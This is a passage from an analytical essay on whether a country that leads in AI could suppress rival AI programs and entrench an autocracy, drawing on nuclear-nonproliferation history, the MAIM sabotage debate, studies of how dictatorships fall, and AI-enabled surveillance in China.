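China has mostly resembled the copier. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, but by December 3 Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's scale to Kimi's 337. Some evidence suggests that open models are improving faster than closed ones. Mozilla calculates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's figure for recent frontier models is about three and a half months,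 and at that rate open models are not gaining on them.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In July, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. McGuire reads NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) as placing the model about six months behind. Yet Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

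A follower that is only slightly behind may still be able to defend itself. To catch up, it has to improve faster than the leader, and having more compute is the most dependable way to do that. Chinese companies have never had more compute than their American rivals. If China took the lead soon, the democracies would probably still have more compute, but they could lose that advantage if China stayed ahead long enough to build a better chip industry.

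## Whether the leader could stop rivals from building AI

Other countries would keep trying to build comparable AI after losing the race, so the leader would have to stop all of them for as long as it meant to stay dominant. It could withhold chips, sabotage software, make threats, demand inspections, bomb data centers or occupy a rival's territory. The more forceful methods carry greater risks, and every method depends on knowing what the rival is doing. Governments have used or considered nearly all of these methods against nuclear weapons programs since 1945, which provides some evidence of how long suppression lasts.

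### Withholding materials and sabotaging machines

The mildest method is to refuse to sell a rival what it needs, as the United States does with its best chips. The seller has to track the chips after they leave the factory, loses sales, and gives the buyer a reason to make its own. China could not copy this policy today, because other countries make the best chips. But it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several of them.

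The United States and Britain tried something similar from 1944, when they began buying as much of the known uranium supply as they could. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore. But the Soviets mined enough in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe they occupied, and tested a bomb in August 1949. That July, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

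Sabotage requires much more detailed knowledge, because the attacker has to get inside the rival's systems and understand the equipment. It also risks retaliation if the victim identifies the attacker. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to halt superintelligence development, says the worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. By 2013 Iran had about twice as many centrifuges as before the attack.

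An AI program might recover even faster. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Malware that destroys chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different organizations, any of which could stop it by switching off the power. MIRI also describes war games in which the American and Chinese teams repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down but neither stopped, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

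### Threats and inspections

To stop a rival with threats, the leader has to notice disobedience and be willing to carry the threats out. America's nuclear monopoly looked like an ideal opportunity to do this. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became dangerous. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

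President Truman never issued such an ultimatum. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning much of western Europe. In April 1950 NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, rejected preventive war, arguing that a nuclear attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that many Americans would find one morally repugnant.

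A leader with far better AI might have fewer military reasons to hold back, and an autocrat would worry less about public disgust. But autocracies have held back too. In 1969, after border fighting with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never attacked them, even though it had about 10,000 warheads and China had perhaps 50.

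Threats have worked better against countries that depended on the country making them. The United States pressed South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in 1988 to give up their nuclear weapons programs, and both needed American protection. A leader in AI could also offer something in return. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's proposal that a victorious United States promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and share the benefits of superintelligence, if China accepts limits on its AI. A victorious autocracy could offer democracies the same bargain, but the democracies would have no way to enforce it once they had given up their own AI.

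Inspection would let the leader see much more, but the leader would first have to get inspectors into rival countries. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production, from the mines onwards. It would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused to open its territory while its rival was still armed, and the United States had no acceptable way to force it.

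Iraq accepted intrusive inspections in 1991 only because it had lost a war. Over the next seven years, inspectors dismantled its nuclear program, backed by economic sanctions and occasional air strikes. The inspections worked, but the United States was never sure that they had. In 2003 it invaded to remove weapons of mass destruction and found no stockpiles. A dominant country that relied on inspections to stop rivals from building AI might face the same problem, since failing to find a program does not prove that none exists.

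### Bombing and occupation

A strike destroys only what the attacker has found. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. Iraq then began a larger, secret program to enrich uranium, which foreign governments badly underestimated until the 1991 war. A similar Israeli strike in 2007 did end Syria's effort, at least so far. Syria had only one reactor and could not replace it quickly, and a civil war began there four years later.

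The United States failed to stop North Korea, one of the poorest countries in Asia, from building nuclear weapons, even though it knew where the reactor was. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor, at Yongbyon, but North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul, and a strike could have started a war with enormous casualties. Instead, the two governments made a deal that froze the reactor for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and went on to build dozens.

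Holding Iran back took much longer. Sabotage and assassinations slowed its program for years, but by June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly weapons grade. In 2026 the two countries attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran still had no bomb, but keeping it from building one had taken two decades of increasing force and ended in open war.

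That war also included what is believed to be the first deliberate bombing of data centers. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that the attack took down two of the three data center clusters in Amazon's Emirates cloud region. An Iranian news agency said the aim in Bahrain was to learn how such centers supported enemy forces. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) notes that the American military uses Amazon's cloud, in part to run Claude for intelligence work, but that nobody has established whether the strikes disrupted it.

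The attack showed that cheap drones can disable a modern data center. It is weaker evidence about whether a government would bomb one in peacetime, because Iran was already at war. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* describes the strikes as part of Iran's response to the assault that killed Khamenei. Bombing also would not end an AI program permanently, because a country can rebuild a destroyed data center, train its models elsewhere or spread the training over many sites, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

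Occupying a rival would let the leader monitor it most closely, because the leader's own people would control the laboratories and factories. In 1945 American troops in Japan cut up the country's cyclotrons, machines used in nuclear research, and sank them at sea. The occupiers' control of Japan and West Germany ended after a few years, and both countries later became capable of making nuclear weapons. They did not make them, largely because their alliances with the United States protected them. An autocracy would have to overcome American nuclear forces before it could occupy the United States.

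### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Today nine have them. Most countries never tried to build them, and outside pressure stopped or delayed several that did, but it failed against the Soviet Union and China. If AI followed the same pattern, a leader could hold back many weaker countries for decades, but it would find it much harder to hold back another great power. To dominate the world, it would have to hold back every other great power.

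Some features of AI make it easier to suppress than nuclear weapons. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these centers give off too much heat to build underground easily. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

But the amount of hardware needed for a given level of AI keeps falling, because researchers find more efficient methods. A plutonium bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium, as it did in 1945. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes a data center with 1,000 megawatts of power today, and that better methods cut the requirement to a third every year:

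| Years from now | Power needed for the same model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 megawatts |
| 2 | 111 megawatts |
| 5 | 4 megawatts |
| 10 | 17 kilowatts |

After five years, the work would need only as much power as an ordinary office complex can draw, and after ten years, only as much as about a dozen American homes can. Better chips would reduce the requirement further. Efficiency cannot improve at this rate forever, but a leader that only searched satellite pictures for giant data centers would not be safe for long.

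Whether the leader needs to stop rivals from building older models depends on what it fears. If it fears losing a war, it can ignore models that are ten years out of date, as long as its own have kept improving. But if it fears a weapon that an old model could help design, such as an engineered disease, it has to suppress that level of AI permanently and everywhere.

Faster research would also give inspectors less time. Suppose they have a 60 percent chance each year of discovering a secret project. A five-year project has only a 1 percent chance of escaping them, but a one-year project has a 40 percent chance.

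### Policing the world with loyal AI

A dominant power might overcome these problems by using loyal AI to watch everyone, as in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. Finnveden and colleagues think it would need to control access to powerful weapons and prevent unauthorized space travel. It might also have to stop some ideas or technologies from spreading, possibly including better AI, because a loyal AI might not understand what a more capable one was doing. The dominant power would therefore need to have the best AI itself, perhaps by banning anything better. If it could enforce a worldwide ban on AI research, the amount of hardware needed to build AI would also stop falling.

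The paper also considers a more extreme policy, assigning an AI to each person to watch them all the time. In 2022, eight specialized chips that together did perhaps as much computation as a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade. A sixfold fall would bring the cost down to about the size of today's world economy, and a 300-fold fall would bring it down to about 2 percent of that.

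A power that only wanted to prevent rival AI could watch far fewer people. If 10 million people had the necessary skills or equipment, watching all of them would cost less than $900 billion a year even at 2022 prices. The United States spends roughly $900 billion a year on its armed forces, so cost probably would not stop such a regime from policing AI.

Finnveden and colleagues assume the harder requirements, which are unchallenged supremacy and AI that stays loyal. They say their main uncertainty about security is hacking, since one flaw could do worldwide damage where power is very centralized. They do not explain how a country that is only ahead would get its inspectors into American laboratories or its sensors into American chip factories. Until it did, its rivals could attack its AI program.

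### Sabotaging the leader first

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country making a bid for dominance through AI must assume that rivals will disable its project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM the country that is behind acts before the leader finishes. It would start with spying and covert sabotage. If these failed, it could move to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers, and finally to attacks on other targets, which would give the leader several chances to back down.

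In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same three writers consider a case in which Beijing is ahead and its AI is about to start improving itself. They think Beijing's rivals might threaten sabotage rather than give up their power. If such threats worked, an autocracy could lead in AI without being able to turn its lead into domination. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it.

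The first objection is that governments may not see enough of a rival's AI work to know when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centers are visible from outside but new algorithms are not. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. A government could mistake a harmless cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance and attack it, or miss a real bid until too late. Arnold thinks Western spies have the harder job, because China puts fewer limits on its counterintelligence services and its AI companies have to assist the government. If so, MAIM would work better for an autocracy trying to stop a democracy than the other way round.

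Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest demanding them under threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this circular because a country needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Without them, it would have to threaten targets that might have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

Even with good intelligence, it is hard to decide when to act. Hendrycks has suggested that sabotage would be justified once AI research is fully automated. MIRI objects that waiting this long leaves almost no margin for error, and that automation happens gradually. OpenAI's agents, for example, have gradually taken over more of its research, with no single moment when a rival would obviously have had to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. They also think a threat can deter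 without an exact threshold, as the threat of retaliation for cyberattacks on the American power grid seems to have done.

A leader might also ignore a threat of sabotage. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a country that stops its project loses the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. The leader therefore has little reason to stop and may as well risk continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting the project would still use up resources, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal the leader's intentions. This reply works only if the rival would then be willing to escalate.

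The most serious doubt is whether rivals would be willing to sabotage the leader's AI projects, because the leader can deter sabotage too. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China could make the same threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, only missile strikes would be left, and relying on those would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's efforts against Iran's nuclear program, but Iran, unlike China, could not destroy American cities. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that any race to superintelligence carries a risk of escalation, and that a clear ladder of responses would reduce it.

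MAIM can be useful without lasting forever. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that it will hold for "some years", until countries find a more stable arrangement. The side that is behind can settle for delaying the leader, because it may catch up in the meantime, while a leader that wants permanent control must suppress its rivals without ever failing. Efforts to stop nuclear programs have often delayed them but rarely stopped them permanently. That pattern favors the side that is behind, unless the leader's AI is improving so fast that a few months' delay makes little difference.

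RAND researchers have proposed less dangerous ways to buy time. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against new AI-enabled weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends both resilience and mutual restraint. A country with spare chips, backup power and copies of its models stored in many places would be harder for any leader to suppress, and would have less reason to attack first.

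### The fear of being trampled

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed close to a decisive advantage. They use "trampling" to mean a dominant country ending another's existence as a state. A government that expected to be trampled might start a war to prevent it, even at some risk of nuclear escalation and even if the advantage it feared was technically impossible. Fear of a rival's growing strength has contributed to wars before. In 1914, some German generals wanted to fight Russia before it finished rearming.

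Patell and Guest discuss two reasons a promise of restraint is hard to believe. A country's behavior today is weak evidence of what it would do with vastly more power. Its aims could also change, either because new leaders took over or because the existing ones found domination more tempting once it was within reach. Making sacrifices to show good intentions does not solve the problem. An aggressive country has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable, so it would be just as willing to make them.

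The two suggest combining several partial remedies. Congress could have more say over first strikes, and presidents could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write the same respect into the documents that set out how their AI should behave. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments.

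Most of these promises would be less credible coming from an autocracy. No independent legislature could stop the ruler from ordering an attack, and the ruler could have the AI retrained in secret. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a dictator would not face voters at all. Chips held abroad would be a better guarantee because they would not depend on the regime's own institutions, but a ruler who expected to gain the whole world might not mind losing them.

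Democracies would therefore have good reason to fear an autocracy with a large lead, but they might not act on that fear in time. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centers as unthinkable. Leaders would have to be very sure of the danger before risking war with a nuclear power.

That decision would depend partly on how long they expected the danger to last. Patell and Guest point out that a rival who thinks the leader's advantage is temporary needs reassurance only until it passes. But a rival who thinks the advantage is permanent needs a promise that will never be broken, which no government can give. The more firmly democracies believe that an autocratic victory would be permanent, the more reason they have to attack before it is complete. An autocracy that knows this has more reason to hide its progress or attack first.

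## Why autocracies have fallen

An autocracy that had beaten every foreign rival could still lose power to its own generals, people or reformers. Aschenbrenner and Amodei think AI could protect it from most of these dangers. Without AI, autocracies have been fragile, and political scientists have worked out how nearly all those that fell since 1946 ended.

### Who removes dictators

People tend to picture a dictator falling to a crowd in the capital's main square, but insiders are a much more common danger. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power irregularly between 1946 and 2008. The count leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by ruling bodies and hereditary successions. He could establish what happened to 303 of the leaders:

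| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure for democracy | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls it a coup whenever insiders force a leader out, whether or not they are soldiers. His definition includes Leonid Brezhnev's bloodless replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

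Svolik's explanation is that dictators need allies, such as generals and party bosses, and no independent court can enforce their agreement to share power. If a dictator takes more than the agreed share, the allies' only defense is to threaten a coup. A few dictators become so powerful that this threat no longer works, and they usually lose office in some other way. Stalin died of a stroke, an American invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi. A ruler who had won an AI race might be just as safe from a coup by allies, in which case the 68 percent figure would be a poor guide.

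Uprisings and insiders can also bring down an autocracy together. In December 1989, after nearly a decade of severe shortages, a crowd of about 100,000 turned on the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu at a rally his government had called. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. As protests spread, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days soldiers had arrested him.

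### The end of a leader, a regime or autocracy itself

A dictator's fall often changes only the person in charge. After Islamic extremists killed President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, took over and ruled for almost 30 years.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz separate such cases from real changes of regime in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). They define a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine who can become leader and whose interests count. They identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years, while leaders lasted about seven years on average.

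How long an autocracy lasted depended heavily on its type. In what Geddes and colleagues call a military regime, officers govern together and can restrain their leader. These regimes had about a 13 percent chance of ending each year, so half would be gone in five years. Monarchies had about a 2 percent chance, so half would last 34 years. Personal dictatorships, in which one ruler controls policy and appointments, usually ended when that ruler fell. Regimes run by a dominant party lasted much longer than military or personal ones and often survived a change of leader. China has this kind of regime, and its Communist Party has ruled for 77 years, slightly longer than the Soviet party did.

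About 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes therefore led to democracy. Democracy followed less than one time in five when a coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion forced the regime out, but nearly three times in four when the regime lost an election or changed its own rules. These percentages don't account for other differences between the countries, which may explain the gap.

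In Iran, mass protests ended the Shah's monarchy in 1979, and clerics then set up a new autocracy. Geddes and colleagues count two Iranian regimes since 1925, with no democracy in between. The monarchy was not permanent, but an Iranian born in 1925 could have lived to 100 without experiencing democracy. *How Dictatorships Work*, by the same three political scientists, says that most people have lived under autocracy since humans first settled in communities.

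The end of the regime may be enough to free people in other countries. The collapse of the Soviet Union freed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are still democracies, while Russia returned to autocracy under Vladimir Putin. A dominant autocracy might likewise give way to one that was just as harsh at home but too weak to control other countries. But the new rulers might keep the old empire. After the Tsar fell in 1917, the Bolsheviks won back most of the Russian Empire within about five years. Rulers who inherited an AI-equipped army and police force might keep their empire without having to fight for it.

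### Hidden bad news and uncorrected mistakes

Coups and revolts often have deeper causes. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian governments are bad at foreseeing disasters, because drawing attention to a problem looks like dissent. They also concentrate power so much that one person's misjudgment can ruin a country. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler made defeat far more likely by declaring war on the United States.

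The worst example is China's Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialize the countryside, during which about 30 million people starved. Local officials reported harvests much larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on those reports. In 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in a private letter to Mao, who dismissed him and continued the campaign.

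Bad information makes autocracies govern terribly, but whether it brings them down is much less clear. Mao stayed in power until he died. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

Mistakes in foreign policy are more dangerous to a regime than domestic ones, because it does not control foreign armies. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost to Britain within weeks, and handed over power to an elected government the next year. The defeat had discredited the generals, even though nobody invaded Argentina.

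Economic decline can also weaken a regime, though researchers have disagreed about how much. Adam Przeworski and colleagues concluded in *Democracy and Development* that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues object that this study counted only transitions to democracy, so it missed every case in which a dictatorship fell in a crisis and another dictatorship replaced it.

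### Living next to freer countries

Stalin's and Mao's successors were less brutal, and Caplan thinks the most important reason was probably that freer countries existed. People in those countries were visibly richer and happier. Senior communists were the most likely to see this, and many lost faith in their own system. In 1989 Boris Yeltsin, then a rising Soviet politician, visited a supermarket in Houston and later wrote that the comparison with home made him despair. In 1991 he led Russia out of the Soviet Union.

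A regime could protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea has. But it would then miss new ideas and fall behind, until foreign countries could overthrow it at little risk. Caplan calls this trade-off the totalitarian dilemma.

The theory rests on very few cases. Caplan admits that the falls of the Soviet bloc's communist governments were so interconnected that they amount to a single data point. He also thinks the dilemma is much milder for ordinary authoritarian governments, and says that China became one after Mao. Chinese officials who visit New York or London today see richer countries, but they come home to high-speed trains and a far higher standard of living than their parents had. They have less reason to lose faith than Soviet officials did.

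### Whether autocracies can innovate

The dilemma would be milder still if an autocracy could keep up technologically without giving its people much freedom. Many Western observers long believed it could not. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a "king's dilemma", in which a ruler can either keep tight control and accept slow growth, or relax control and risk being overthrown. New ideas depend on good universities, honest funding and open discussion, and autocrats tend to damage all of these.

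Jennifer Lind argues in Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) that China found a way around the problem. Its government let students and scientists travel, welcomed foreign investors and allowed private companies to thrive, but kept firm political control. It often made sensitive information slow to reach or buried it under other content, rather than simply banning it. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of France, Germany and Japan. Chinese companies are among the world leaders in electric cars, batteries and commercial drones.

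Skeptics answer that China has an aging population, heavy debts and a weak property market, and that its inventions have not yet raised productivity much. Lind grants that they may prove right. Still, the claim that autocracies cannot innovate no longer holds as a general rule. Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones, which is further evidence against it.

However, China's methods depend on the rest of the world. Foreign investment brought in technology, and Chinese scientists learned from research networks that included freer countries. If an autocracy dominated the world and made every country as closed as itself, it would lose that source of ideas. But it might not need those ideas, either because AI could do the inventing or because no competitor would be left to overtake it.

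### Whether AI would give rulers better information

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could make collecting all information in one place an advantage for autocrats rather than a handicap. One clear benefit of automated reporting is that it doesn't depend on officials who may lie to protect their careers. If Mao had had satellite estimates of the harvest, local officials could not have hidden the shortage so easily.

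Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, reply that AI could instead strengthen a regime's own ideology and fantasies. Officials falsify the numbers that affect their careers, and a system trained on false numbers will produce false conclusions. Democracies have biased AI too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose the bias. In an autocracy, an error is more likely to reinforce itself. For example, police software might label a district disloyal, and the resulting extra arrests would look like proof of disloyalty.

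Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, calls these arguments plausible but unproven, and describes a supporting experiment by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a Chinese company's software for detecting politically sensitive content. The software was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, because people had stopped writing the kind of posts it needed to learn from. According to Yang's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy fell most in a crisis, when people say what they really think. Training on more censored posts barely helped.

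Adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter did help. The censors therefore benefit from free speech in other countries, and a regime that silenced the whole world would lose its best training data. However, people abroad do not write exactly as people in China would if they were free to. Users in China also keep inventing puns and code words to get past the censors (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

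Yang's experiment tested software that classifies posts, which is much simpler than a frontier model. A model trained on centuries of history and the writings of people who lived through revolutions might detect discontent that no Chinese user has dared to express. It could retain this ability even if the regime later censored everything, though slang and grievances would change over time.

China's rules for AI could make its models less useful for this purpose. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC state centric AI governance weakens protection of rights*, the 2023 rules in practice require companies to keep politically sensitive material out of training data and to block forbidden answers. But the government could exempt a model meant only for its leaders, just as autocracies run secret opinion polls that only officials may read. Such a model would be easier to build if most of the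 censorship came from added instructions or filters rather than from gaps in the training data. *Inside the black box* (2026) provides some evidence that it does, describing a study in which Chinese models censored more than others even when answering in English, a language with plenty of uncensored text to learn from.

Propaganda can still reach such a model through ordinary web pages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplies up to 17.8 percent of the web text available in Uyghur. A model trained to detect discontent among Uyghurs, a minority that China represses heavily, would learn part of their language from the government's articles.

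AI would not solve the whole problem. The engineers who train a model fear their superiors and might teach it to avoid conclusions that could get them fired. Even if the model is accurate, rulers can reject good information, as Stalin did in 1941. AI is more likely to help when subordinates hide bad news than when the ruler refuses to believe it.

### A regime without rivals

All 280 regimes that Geddes and colleagues studied had foreign rivals, and many depended on foreign support. Dominant-party dictatorships became about half as common when the Cold War ended. The failure rates of the 280 regimes therefore cannot simply be applied to an autocracy that ruled the world.

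Caplan expects such a regime to be much more stable, because its elite would have no better system to compare it with and no competitor to keep up with, so it could stagnate safely. He thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states would be nearly as stable, as long as none of them liberalized. Svolik's figures suggest that the absence of foreign rivals would add less stability than Caplan expects, since foreign intervention removed only 16 of the 303 leaders, and generals do not need a foreign rival to stage a coup. But his figures cover only how each leader fell, so they don't measure foreign influence of the kind that changed Soviet leaders' minds.

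The closest historical examples also differ in how long they lasted. In 221 BC the state of Qin conquered the last of its Chinese rivals, and its king became the First Emperor. After he died 11 years later, courtiers forged an order that put a younger son on the throne. Revolts broke out, and by 206 BC the dynasty had fallen. The Tokugawa shoguns, who closed Japan to most foreigners in the 1630s, ruled for more than 250 years in all. They fell within 15 years of the arrival of American warships in 1853. Both regimes still had rivals, since Qin faced hostile nomads to its north and Japan could not keep foreign powers out forever.

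Suppose a regime has the same 2 percent yearly risk of falling as the monarchies in Geddes and colleagues' data, and that three-quarters of that risk comes from foreign rivals. Both assumptions are generous to the regime. Without rivals, its risk would fall to 0.5 percent a year. It would then have a 61 percent chance of lasting a century, but less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. To last that long, it would also have to prevent most of the coups, revolts and changes of heart that need no foreign help.

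## Surveillance and the loss of popular leverage

AI could protect an autocracy from its own people in two ways. First, it could analyze what everyone writes, says and does to find opponents before they organize. Second, it could make rulers less dependent on their people. Rulers now need people to work, pay taxes, obey orders and serve as soldiers, which gives them popular leverage, the power to hurt rulers by refusing. If machines did the work and the fighting, a strike or a mutiny would no longer matter.

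Surveillance can protect a regime, and so can not needing its citizens, but a regime can have either protection without the other. East Germany watched its citizens closely but could not run without them, while a ruler with a robot workforce and a robot army might not care what anyone thought.

### Why revolts surprise everyone

In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran to be very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Even the revolutionaries did not foresee his fall. In December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from France, were still looking for a country that would take him when his visa ran out the following April.

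The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains such surprises by what he calls preference falsification. People who hate a government pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak, because speaking out is dangerous. Since nearly everyone pretends, nobody knows how many others feel the same way. In Kuran's model, a person publicly joins the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

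Here S is the share of society, weighted by influence, that the person expects to side with the opposition. F(S) is the personal benefit of siding with the opposition, such as comradeship and social support, and it grows as the opposition grows. Likewise, f(1 − S) is the benefit of siding with the government. The person's private opinion, x, runs from 0 (complete agreement with the government) to 1 (complete agreement with the opposition), and N is the satisfaction of expressing it honestly. The formula leaves out whether a revolution would make the country better, because one person's choice hardly affects that. People whose private opinions strongly favor the opposition join it early, and the rest wait until S is high enough.

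Suppose ten people all want the government gone. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. The protest grows to ten. But suppose the police quietly arrest the person who would have joined second. The first protester then stands alone and the other eight stay at home, so the government looks popular even though they are as unhappy as before.

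In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. East Germans had hidden their opinions so well that they misled one another about the chances of a successful uprising. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on October 9, 1989, and several times as many marched two weeks later. The Berlin Wall opened on November 9.

### What cheap surveillance changes

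The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and at least 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. It needed so many because people had to open the letters and listen to the tapes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that states spied on their citizens long before AI, but that AI greatly reduces the money and labor surveillance requires.

As a rough estimate, suppose each of China's 1.4 billion people produces 10,000 words a day that the government can record. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day could keep up with 12 people, so the state would need about 117 million human readers. If AI could read a million words for 15 cents, roughly the price of the cheapest models today, the reading would cost about $770 million a year. Recording and transcribing speech would cost more, but China already spends well over $100 billion a year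 on domestic security.

With this information, the police could arrest the few people whose example the rest would follow, and frighten others into silence. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people who weigh what they want to say against the chance and severity of punishment. The model predicts more self-censorship in Russia than in China, because Russia's newer system inspects internet traffic more deeply than China's does. One piece of supporting evidence is that visits to Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics fell immediately after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much of the internet the American government was monitoring, although no law or punishment had changed.

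A government can also make the opposition look smaller than it is, which lowers S directly. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) reports that Chinese police have software that can attack websites and plant fake posts in online discussions. Language models would make these posts cheaper to produce and more convincing.

The weakness of mass screening is false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 people in China would organize a protest if given the chance, and AI judges 99 percent of people correctly. It would find nearly all of the 140,000 organizers, but it would also flag about 14 million other people, or a hundred for every real organizer. A careful government would have to investigate everyone flagged, while a ruthless one could lock them all up without checking.

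### Xinjiang

China came close to doing this in Xinjiang, the northwestern region where most Uyghurs live. A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines records from checkpoints, cameras and phones and flags people as suspicious, sometimes just for using a particular file-sharing app. According to a leaked official bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and arrested another 706. Most outside estimates of the camps' peak population are about a million or more.

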